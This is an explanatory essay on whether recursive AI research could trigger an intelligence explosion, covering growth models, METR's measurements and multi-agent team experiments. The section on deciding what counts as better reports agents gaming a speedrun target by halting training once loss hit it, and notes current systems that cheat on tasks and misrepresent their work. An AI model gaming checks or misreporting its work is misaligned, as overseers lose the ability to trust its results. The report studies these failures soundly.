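1. If there is a machine more intelligent than people, there is an AI₁. This is true by definition.
2. If any AIₙ exists, then, absent defeaters, it will create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ.
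3. If the series continues without end, it reaches superintelligence.

Almost everything depends on the second premise, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation instead gained half as much as the one before, say 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, the total gain would never exceed 20 points, however many generations followed. Chalmers knew that returns might diminish in this way. He thought they were unlikely to do so early enough to prevent superintelligence, but he had no measurements to support this.

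Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) turned the premise into an empirical question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. These returns would play the same role as the factor k in a nuclear reactor, which determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies out. Yudkowsky's evidence includes human evolution. The human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and natural selection produced the difference in just a few million years. He argues that if each gain in intelligence had required many times more effort than the last, evolution should have slowed drastically long before it produced humans.

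That is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. But selection for intelligence may have grown stronger as language and tools made intelligence more useful, which would hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky recognised that such evidence can be interpreted in competing ways, and proposed that each side write its assumed returns as a formula that could be proved wrong by historical evidence.

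### What an AI system can improve

Genewein and colleagues stress that recursive improvement can take many forms. An AI system can improve the code and algorithms behind AI, for example by finding a training procedure that reaches the same loss with less computation. It can also improve the data used to train later models, and Genewein and colleagues think this is plausibly happening already.

Third, AI systems could improve how agents divide their labour, for example by having some propose experiments while others run or criticise them. This requires no training, so it can take effect the same day, whereas a better pretraining method helps only after someone has trained a model with it. The three kinds of improvement can also reinforce one another. For example, a better-organised team of agents might find a better algorithm, and the resulting model might write better training data.

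AI could also help design faster chips, but companies would then have to manufacture them and build data centres. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) therefore concentrates on software, which companies can use almost immediately. Its more than twenty authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

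In the proposed mechanism, AI systems that get better and faster at research and development enlarge the effective workforce, which then produces still better systems, which enlarge it again. By one estimate, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, the computing power of one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. After full automation, even the present rate of efficiency gains would multiply that workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

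Other technologies have had feedback loops without causing explosive growth. Better computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, but people still did much of the work, and their number grew slowly. Chan and colleagues expect AI to differ because it could take over a growing share of the tasks, until each software advance speeds up nearly all of the process that produces the next one.

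### A model of the feedback

Economists who study research use an equation that can express both the feedback and the resistance to it:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × E^m

Here A is the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast that level rises. E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves. The exponent m measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If m is 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way.

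With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive b, the growth rate falls as A rises. The situation changes if AI does all the research. When A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research, so E doubles too. Putting E proportional to A into the equation gives

(dA/dt) / A = k × A^(m−b)

where k is another constant. The left side is the growth rate. If m exceeds b, it rises as A rises, and progress speeds up. If m is smaller than b, AI researchers still make progress, but ever more slowly. Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−m) times as long as the last. The table takes b as 1 and supposes that the first doubling takes a year:

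| m | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 1 year |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 8 years |

A modest difference in one exponent therefore determines whether progress accelerates or slows. Economists usually assume that m is at most 1, and progress then accelerates only if b is less than m. For example, it would accelerate if m = 0.6 and b = 0.5, though each doubling would still take 93% as long as the last.

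The model also covers partial automation. Suppose people still do part of the work, so doubling AI labour multiplies total research effort by only 2^s. Progress then accelerates only if s × m exceeds b. If m is one and a half times b, s has to exceed two thirds. AI can therefore speed up research considerably without making the loop self-sustaining, though that might change later, when less of the work depends on people.

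Ord points out a larger gap in these models. A usually stands for efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and he says nobody has properly modelled an explosion in intelligence. A thousandfold rise in A could mean a thousand times as many researchers who are no cleverer than before. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer. But an enormous expert-level workforce would lead to superintelligence only if quantity can make up for quality or if the workforce discovers how to build more intelligent AI.

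### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate m and b from the history of AI software by comparing how fast efficiency rose with how fast research effort grew. They usually report the ratio m/b, which they call r. If r is above 1, progress accelerates after full automation. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

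That is much faster than the example in the table, partly because efficiency already more than doubles each year. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that it grows three- to sixfold a year. Starting from sixfold growth with b = 1, the equation gives a tenfold faster pace after about seven months if m is 1.9, and after two and a half years if m is 1.2. The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows precisely.

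Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) gave a much wider range, from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They guessed that there was about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' worth. These are judgements about uncertain inputs, and the lower part of their range implies no intelligence explosion.

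AI companies hired more researchers and bought more computing power at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the historical data which caused the gains, and more data of the same kind would not help. After automation, research labour could multiply while the supply of chips grew much more slowly. If past gains came mainly from larger experiments, past values of r would overstate the gains from automation.

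### Computing power and time

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses ten years of data from four AI developers to estimate how well research labour can substitute for computing power. If it substitutes easily, a developer with a fixed stock of chips can make up for running fewer experiments by thinking harder about each one. Otherwise, extra researchers mostly wait for computing time, and even a hundredfold increase in their number achieves little.

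Whitfill and Wu found that labour looked like a good substitute for computing power when they used total computing power for research, but that the two looked like strong complements when they assumed that experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. Chan and colleagues accept that a software explosion would not be possible in the second case. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Developers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier, but they can already use scaling laws to extrapolate a long way from small models, and further research might improve such extrapolations.

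Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI made 90 per cent of the work instantaneous and people did the rest at the usual speed, research would run only ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues report that Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek found in 2026 that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. There are no good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they matter.

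Training runs also take time, currently up to three months or more. The equation above leaves this out because it treats improvement as continuous. When m is greater than b, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, about 7.7 years in the table's first row. Ord doubts that anyone who uses these models expects A to become infinite, but he shows that the models become inaccurate before that point. AI improves in steps, and each cycle of the loop takes what he calls the generation time. If that time has a minimum, only finitely many steps can happen before any given date, so A cannot become infinite, however large the steps are.

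In 1985, the physicist and AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the time each generation takes shrinks toward zero. Suppose computer speed doubles in two years and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many are complete after four years. Real generation times could not keep shrinking like that, because building a chip factory or training a model always takes some time.

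Growth could still be extremely fast even with a minimum generation time. Suppose that each generation takes a year and adds A² to A. Starting from 2, A reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million in the fourth year. If Ord is right, an infinitely steep curve is therefore less likely, but superintelligence is not much less likely. His argument is also a reason to measure how long each generation takes. If developers can improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, as Chan and colleagues suggest, or train models much more efficiently, they can complete several generations in the time a single pretraining run takes today.

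### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion. The hypothesis predicts that AI's abilities will keep growing at an accelerating rate over a very large range. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that the arguments of Good, Chalmers and Bostrom don't provide it.

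One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The growth model already includes this effect as b, though, and the loop can sustain itself even as ideas get harder to find. Chip density doubled about twenty times in those four decades, while research effort doubled only a little more than four times. If effort were the only cause of progress, r would be nearly 5, far above the threshold. The true value must be lower because the industry also spent far more on factories and equipment.

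Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to stop the growth. They surely will at some point, and Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption. They expect an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, but say nobody knows where the levelling would begin for AI research. If growth levelled off only after software had improved a thousandfold, Thorstad would be right about the mathematics, but AI might already have become superintelligent.

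His most interesting objection is that intelligence might rise slowly even if AI software improved exponentially, because in chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. This is a good reason not to read A as a measure of intelligence, but it does not rule out acceleration. If a chess program gains the same number of rating points from each doubling of computing power, and the doublings come faster and faster, its rating also rises faster and faster. The rating rises more slowly if the doublings slow down, so whether progress accelerates still depends on how m compares with b.

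Thorstad's demand for evidence has held up better than his specific reasons for doubt. The philosophical arguments did not establish the second premise of Chalmers's argument, and there was little direct evidence about AI's contribution to its own development in 2024, though there was more by late 2026.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed investigation is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and saw results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

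The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called that estimate very uncertain. According to passages from the assessment in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

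The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the general improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the baseline period, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the public version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI speeds up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

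Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were right, the whole company would not speed up as much as individuals do on some tasks. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

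Anthropic has also estimated the share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that it rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The share of work is a poor guide to the share of progress, since the tasks that still need close supervision may matter most. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If AI finished 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to help with the remaining work too, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

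None of these figures measures whether the loop can sustain itself, which depends on how much further the next improvement in AI will speed up research and how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close.

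In the growth model, feedback that is weak now could become explosive later. With r at 1.5 and s at 0.1, their product is 0.15, so the feedback would have to be nearly seven times stronger to reach the threshold of 1. If AI took over almost all the research, s would approach 1 and the product would exceed the threshold with no change in r. The disagreement is therefore largely about how soon AI can do the work that people still do. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

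### People and agents on the same problem

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a more direct comparison between human and AI researchers. Contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors, and the code behind each record is public. METR (2026) reviewed the 77 records set up to March 2026, which had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Most of the gain came from fairly shallow changes, such as switching to a newly released software library. But a few contributors had deep ideas, including Muon, a new training algorithm that developers of far larger models later adopted.

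AI agents shared the credit for four of the 77 records, each time with a person. One agent discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a mistake people had missed for months. None of the four contributions was deep, but most recent human contributions weren't either. The records leave out failed attempts, the agents' computing costs and how much guidance people gave them.

In July, METR (2026) tested agents under known conditions. It first estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors said that six of their records had taken about 140 hours and cut training time by 9.8 per cent in total. Using these figures and estimates by an AI judge, METR estimated that each 1 per cent cut took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six models work alone on a record from March, with budgets of up to $10,000 each for AI use and experiments.

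To compare AI agents with people, METR used a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would achieve the same improvement as the agent. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizon was zero. The other four models had horizons from about $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 per cent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60 per cent of those gains and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

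The horizon depends strongly on the assumed cost of human work. For Opus 4.8, it falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 for each 1 per cent improvement, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000. The test probably understated the agents' ability, because they spent 70 to 90 per cent of their money on experiments, many of them wasteful, and started from code that other agents had already improved. METR did not test people and agents working together, which is how most AI research now happens, and OpenAI has since released the stronger GPT-6. The result is therefore weak evidence about AI research as a whole, though it is good evidence of how mid-2026 agents perform on one narrow problem without human help.

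Later models may show the same pattern. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to be unable to do it at all, so spending more on them soon stops helping. METR compares this to apple picking, where a short picker quickly clears the low branches and a second picker of the same height can reach nothing more. If a million copies of one model all think of the same ideas, they add much less than a million different people would, and m is lower for AI labour than the human record suggests. A better model could do tasks that extra copies of the old one could not, so the loop might depend more on improving the researchers than on adding more of them.

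METR's figures for people give more support to an intelligence explosion. The cost of a 1 per cent gain stayed about the same as the speedrun's training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the growth model, this means b is close to zero, so almost any positive m would produce acceleration. The two contributors thought that good ideas were running out but that their growing skill made up for it. METR doubts that the cost would stay as stable over a wider range, and the speedrun's model is far smaller than a frontier model.

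### Deciding what counts as better

Every version of the loop needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Without one, a faster workforce just produces more unhelpful changes. Genewein and colleagues consider this evaluation problem unsolved above the human level. It is worse for recursive improvement than for a single round of training, because each generation builds on the choices of the last.

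The speedrun has a clear goal, which is to reach a given loss in the shortest time, but random variation still misled the agents. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR measured their final programs again and found no gain. Choosing the best of many noisy results creates this illusion. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in its run. If someone measured that many worthless changes once each, with a typical random error of 0.2 per cent, the best would look like an improvement of about 0.6 per cent. Repeated measurements solve the problem, but they take time and computing power.

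Agents also found changes that met the goal without being useful. Some stopped training as soon as the measured loss reached the target, or switched off part of the learning just before that point. The maintainer rejected these because they were fitted too closely to that target. A company that accepted such changes automatically would record steady progress while its training method became more fragile.

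These mistakes were quick to catch because one run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on a large model before they can properly judge a new pretraining method. They can test the method on a small model instead, but the loop is then only as reliable as that proxy. A full test is more trustworthy but makes each generation take longer. Better evaluation could therefore speed up the loop as much as better researchers could.

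Even a reliable measurement may miss important abilities. Chan and colleagues expect training on checked results to suit AI research better than biology, because agents can test their changes quickly. But lower loss does not always mean higher ability, and a high score on checkable tasks does not guarantee good judgement about which research is worth doing. A loop guided by those measures would improve the abilities they capture, and would improve others only if the same changes happened to help them.

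Developers could ask AI systems to judge the work that no program can check. According to Chan and colleagues, current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and using AI to oversee AI reliably remains an unsolved problem. If the system judging the research is a copy of the one that did it, the two are also likely to share blind spots. People who understand the research well enough can correct them, but Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose this expertise as they do less of the work.

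Because of the evaluation problem, AI systems might plausibly improve one another quickly at programming, mathematics and the measurable parts of AI research, but much more slowly at everything else. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in such fields long before it is superhuman in general. Progress in the fast fields might still speed up the slow ones, for instance if better learning algorithms let a model learn more from each laboratory experiment. How much it would do so is an open question, and the growth model cannot be used to answer it, because it represents the level of AI software with a single number.

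## Superhuman ability from many AI systems working together

A huge number of expert-level AI systems would amount to superintelligence only if they could do together what none of them could do alone. Human organisations give some reason to think they could. Companies design airliners, for example, though no one person knows enough to do so. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a research institute, which can solve problems across several fields that no single scholar could solve. Under their definition of superintelligence, a group could qualify even if each member were only as capable as a person. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than today's systems, would qualify.

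### Groups as agents

Genewein and colleagues draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose 2011 work on group agency holds that an organised group can have beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members. A standard puzzle about voting shows how that can happen. Suppose that three people must decide whether to approve a drug, and each would approve it only if it is both safe and effective:

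| | Safe? | Effective? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cat | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the committee votes separately on whether the drug is safe and whether it is effective, then bases its decision on those votes, it approves a drug that two of its three members would reject. The decision depends on the procedure as well as the members, so the committee is a decision-maker in its own right. It is not necessarily a good one, since Ben and Cat may both be right.

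People could design such a group out of AI systems, for example as a fully automated company, or it could form without a designer. Genewein and colleagues cite Eric Drexler's 2019 work for the idea that such groups might emerge from a market in AI services and tools. They separately suggest that an economy of AI agents, coordinated by prices and auctions, might develop abilities that no participant understands. A group could also be centrally controlled, with one managing system directing a huge number of copies of itself. Human firms need layers of managers because one person can talk to only so many people, but an AI manager might communicate with every worker directly.

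These descriptions leave open why the group would be more capable than its members. Researchers have studied four mechanisms that might make it so.

### Parallel search

The simplest way to use many agents is to have each attempt the whole task and keep the best result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give a formula for the gain. If the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly

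μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

The approximation is good only for large N. Calculated exactly, the best of 10 attempts is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. The gain from each additional attempt therefore shrinks quickly. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, 50 agents achieved 81 to 100 per cent of the improvement that 100 agents did.

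Parallel search, in which many agents attempt the same problem, makes it possible to depend on successes that a single agent would rarely achieve. But the best solution is still the work of one agent, which might have found it alone with enough luck. Parallel search also requires a reliable way to recognise the best attempt.

### Division of labour

Dividing the work lets a group finish a job that is too long for one agent's time, or that involves more text than one model can take in. The gain in speed depends on how much of the work can go on side by side. If that fraction is p, then Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the greatest possible speed-up from n workers:

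speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Under Amdahl's law, the speedup from adding workers depends on how much of the job can be done in parallel. If 90% of it can, ten workers can finish about 5.3 times as fast as one. If only 20% can, ten workers are about 1.2 times as fast, and even a million could not exceed 1.25 times. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared this law with the performance of teams of AI agents that wrote software, analysed data and drew graphics. Tasks with more parallel work generally gained more from extra agents, as the law predicts, though the results varied between models.

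The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using teams of up to four agents, and gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. The table shows how the success of the worst and best forms of team differed from that of one agent:

| Task | Worst team | Best team |
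|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Using a team instead of a single agent had an average effect of −0.3 per cent. Financial analysis suited a team because one agent could read company filings while others studied news and business operations, and a coordinator could combine their findings. Making a wall in Minecraft takes three steps: look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft the wall. The teams assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the materials, which a single agent could do immediately, and used up their budget on messages. Teams also tended not to help on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

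People gain from dividing work partly because each person gets better at a speciality through years of practice. Most AI teams lack this advantage. Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation in these teams is often superficial, with one general model receiving different instructions for each role.

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested that arrangement with a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The three agents together completed 76.9 per cent of a set of simulated household tasks, and a single agent completed 75.4 per cent. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the three agents called the model 1.8 times as often as the single agent. A larger model might make better use of the roles.

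### Checking one another's work

Two reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of errors will together miss only 4 per cent if their oversights are independent. If they are copies that overlook the same errors, they will still miss 20 per cent. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from survey statistics to calculate how many independent agents a group of N is worth:

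N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents, from 0 for independent agents to 1 for agents that always agree. If ρ is 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth 2. In their tests, mostly on small models, thirty agents debating hard multiple-choice questions gave no more variety of answers than one agent. Mixing different models was the only remedy they found that raised the limit.

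Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. The most accurate models had the most similar errors, even across companies. A model that judges other models' answers can therefore mark a shared mistake as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve.

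*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made similar errors on 568 forecasting questions, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, averaging three forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Answers leaked into the training data may explain part of this similarity.

Errors that the models share do the most damage in work that only other models can check. They matter less in parallel search, where one success is enough if a proof checker or a program's tests can identify it.

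### Sharing discoveries

A discovery by one agent can help all the others while they are still working. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, studied this with identical agents that had no assigned roles or manager. The agents posted results and failures to a shared log. They had instructions to start with different approaches, and to adopt another agent's approach only if it had clearly produced a better result.

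On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, teams of five agents solved 8.0 per cent of the games on average. The best of five separate agents solved 2.2 per cent, and it took 33 separate agents to match the team. In one game, all 64 attempts by lone agents failed, but teams of five succeeded in 65 per cent of 20 trials. Extra attempts alone can hardly explain this, because even if a lone agent had a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of five separate agents would succeed only 23 per cent of the time.

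Sharing solutions can make a group of agents much more likely to complete a task. Suppose that a task has six hurdles, and each agent has a 50 per cent chance of passing each one. A lone agent passes all six 1.6 per cent of the time, and at least one of five separate agents does so 7.6 per cent of the time. If the five share every solution, the team gets stuck at a hurdle only when all of them fail there, so it passes each hurdle 97 per cent of the time and all six 83 per cent of the time. The complete solution may then combine steps from several agents.

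Park and colleagues found a similar advantage in research. A team of four agents compressed a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes while keeping the required accuracy. The best earlier human version was 2,461 bytes, and the best version by a single agent was 3,160 bytes.

Separate agents did better than communicating ones until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens, because communication took effort before it helped. The gains also depended on a clear measure of progress. On command-line tasks without one, two communicating agents did no better than two separate ones. Improvement was also uneven across the 25 games, and teams of five completed only four of them. Park and colleagues used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, because newer ones solve the games too easily to show a difference.

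The agents in these experiments shared text and files. Copies of one model could also share what they learn by averaging changes to their weights, but none of these experiments tested whether that would make a group better at solving problems.

### The cost of a larger team

A group of ten has 45 pairs of members, but a group of 10,000 has about 50 million, too many for every member to keep up with all the others. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) found that larger teams usually did better on research tasks, but a team of three sometimes beat a team of five.

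Wang and colleagues compared different ways to organise 100 agents, each working for 12 hours on an automatically scored task. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of 12 tasks. On one task, translating a difficult mathematical proof into a form a computer can check, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. The ten small teams also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks where the researchers tested the larger team.

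On those four tasks, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. Copying is a likely reason. In one team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes, which spreads a good idea but can also end the search for a better one. Separate teams continue to pursue different ideas. However, Wang and colleagues ran each large team only one to five times. The biggest teams also saw only some of the posts on the message board, which may have contributed to the drop.

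Adding a manager made teams perform worse than lone agents on the three tasks where the two were compared. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn one another's results only through it. This is a reason for caution about having a single AI direct all the others, though the manager here was a fairly small model. A coordinator did help with financial analysis, where the parts of the task were separate and had to be combined.

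The experiments also differ in what they count as a fair comparison. Kim, Gu and colleagues divided one agent's budget among the whole team, so each member could do less. Wang and colleagues gave every agent the full 12 hours and compared equal numbers of agents. Their lone agents gained little from more time. On one task, working for 12 hours instead of 6 raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7, whereas pairing two agents for 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points. A team is therefore most useful when a lone agent has stopped improving but has not solved the problem.

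### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI ran a far larger group in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how its agents found a flow that does:

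1. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that two of the famous Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group.
2. Staff gave the groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Some tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
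3. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, and solved it.
4. Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
5. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on.
6. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

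The rumours turned out to be about related work by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, which they announced 12 hours before OpenAI's result, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens in the Navier–Stokes effort, an average of about 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

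The run combined parallel search with shared discoveries, and Lean provided a check that did not depend on the agents' agreement. People made the main decisions about how to divide the work between groups. OpenAI has not explained how the 10,000 agents divided the work among themselves, for example whether they specialised or formed smaller teams.

No one has published a comparison with fewer agents given the same number of tokens. OpenAI also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model during the run. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what such a system can do, but weak evidence that it needed 10,000 agents. It still suggests that the decline Wang and colleagues saw at 100 agents is not a general limit on team size.

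### Predicting what a group will do

Some group behaviour can be predicted without tracking every message, much as some weakly emergent patterns follow statistical laws. The formula for parallel search, which uses the mean and spread of scores, correctly predicted whether teams of ten would beat lone agents on 9 of the 12 tasks. Bertalanič and Fortuna used measurements of groups of up to five agents to predict the diversity of answers in groups of up to 30, with an average error of at most 12 per cent.

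Predicting performance across a variety of tasks is harder. A 20-term formula by Kim, Gu and colleagues explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance in cases it had not been fitted to, although it correctly predicted the best way to organise the systems 87 per cent of the time.

Nobody has shown that these regularities hold for millions of agents. One agent's false but persuasive claim could spread through a large group, as the proof-checker trick did among agents in an earlier experiment. A market of AI services would be even harder to predict, because companies would keep replacing the models and changing what they pay for.

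For tasks with a reliable score, researchers can partly explain how a small group of AI systems outperforms its individual members, including the mechanisms, the conditions and some of the quantities involved. Most intellectual work has no such score, so for superintelligence they can explain only how a group could possibly achieve it. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical models can gain what people gain from having different specialities. Developers could test part of this by giving groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents the same unsolved problems and the same total number of tokens, then comparing groups of copies of one model with groups of models trained in different fields.

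## What to expect while the causal account is incomplete

Nobody has a how-actually account of superintelligence, and some sceptics think that nobody should expect superintelligence until someone does. Their argument runs:

1. People should expect a thing only if they know a process that produces it.
2. Superintelligence would require general intelligence, and nobody knows a process that produces general intelligence in a machine.
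3. So people should not expect superintelligence.

Someone who accepts this has no expectation that superintelligence will arrive. That is different from predicting that it never will.

### Deutsch and Larson

The physicist David Deutsch gave a well-known version of the argument in his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012). He has no doubt that artificial general intelligence is possible, because a universal computer could in principle simulate any physical object, including a brain, but he judged that six decades of research had made no progress towards it. Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* summarises his view that the field first needs a major breakthrough in understanding how human thinking works, and that philosophers will have to help.

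Deutsch argued that nobody can specify what a program that thinks like a person should do. A programmer can specify a temperature converter by listing the outputs it must give. But such a program would have to produce new explanations, such as a physicist's next theory, and anyone who could list that theory as a required output would already have it. Deutsch also rejected evolving programs until one thinks like a person, because an automatic judge of the candidates would need the ability they lack.

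On this view, better performance is not a sign of progress. In the version of his essay on the Oxford Martin School website, Deutsch cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which learn useful behaviours from one another without understanding what the behaviours are for. A machine might acquire any number of skills in the same way without getting closer to general intelligence.

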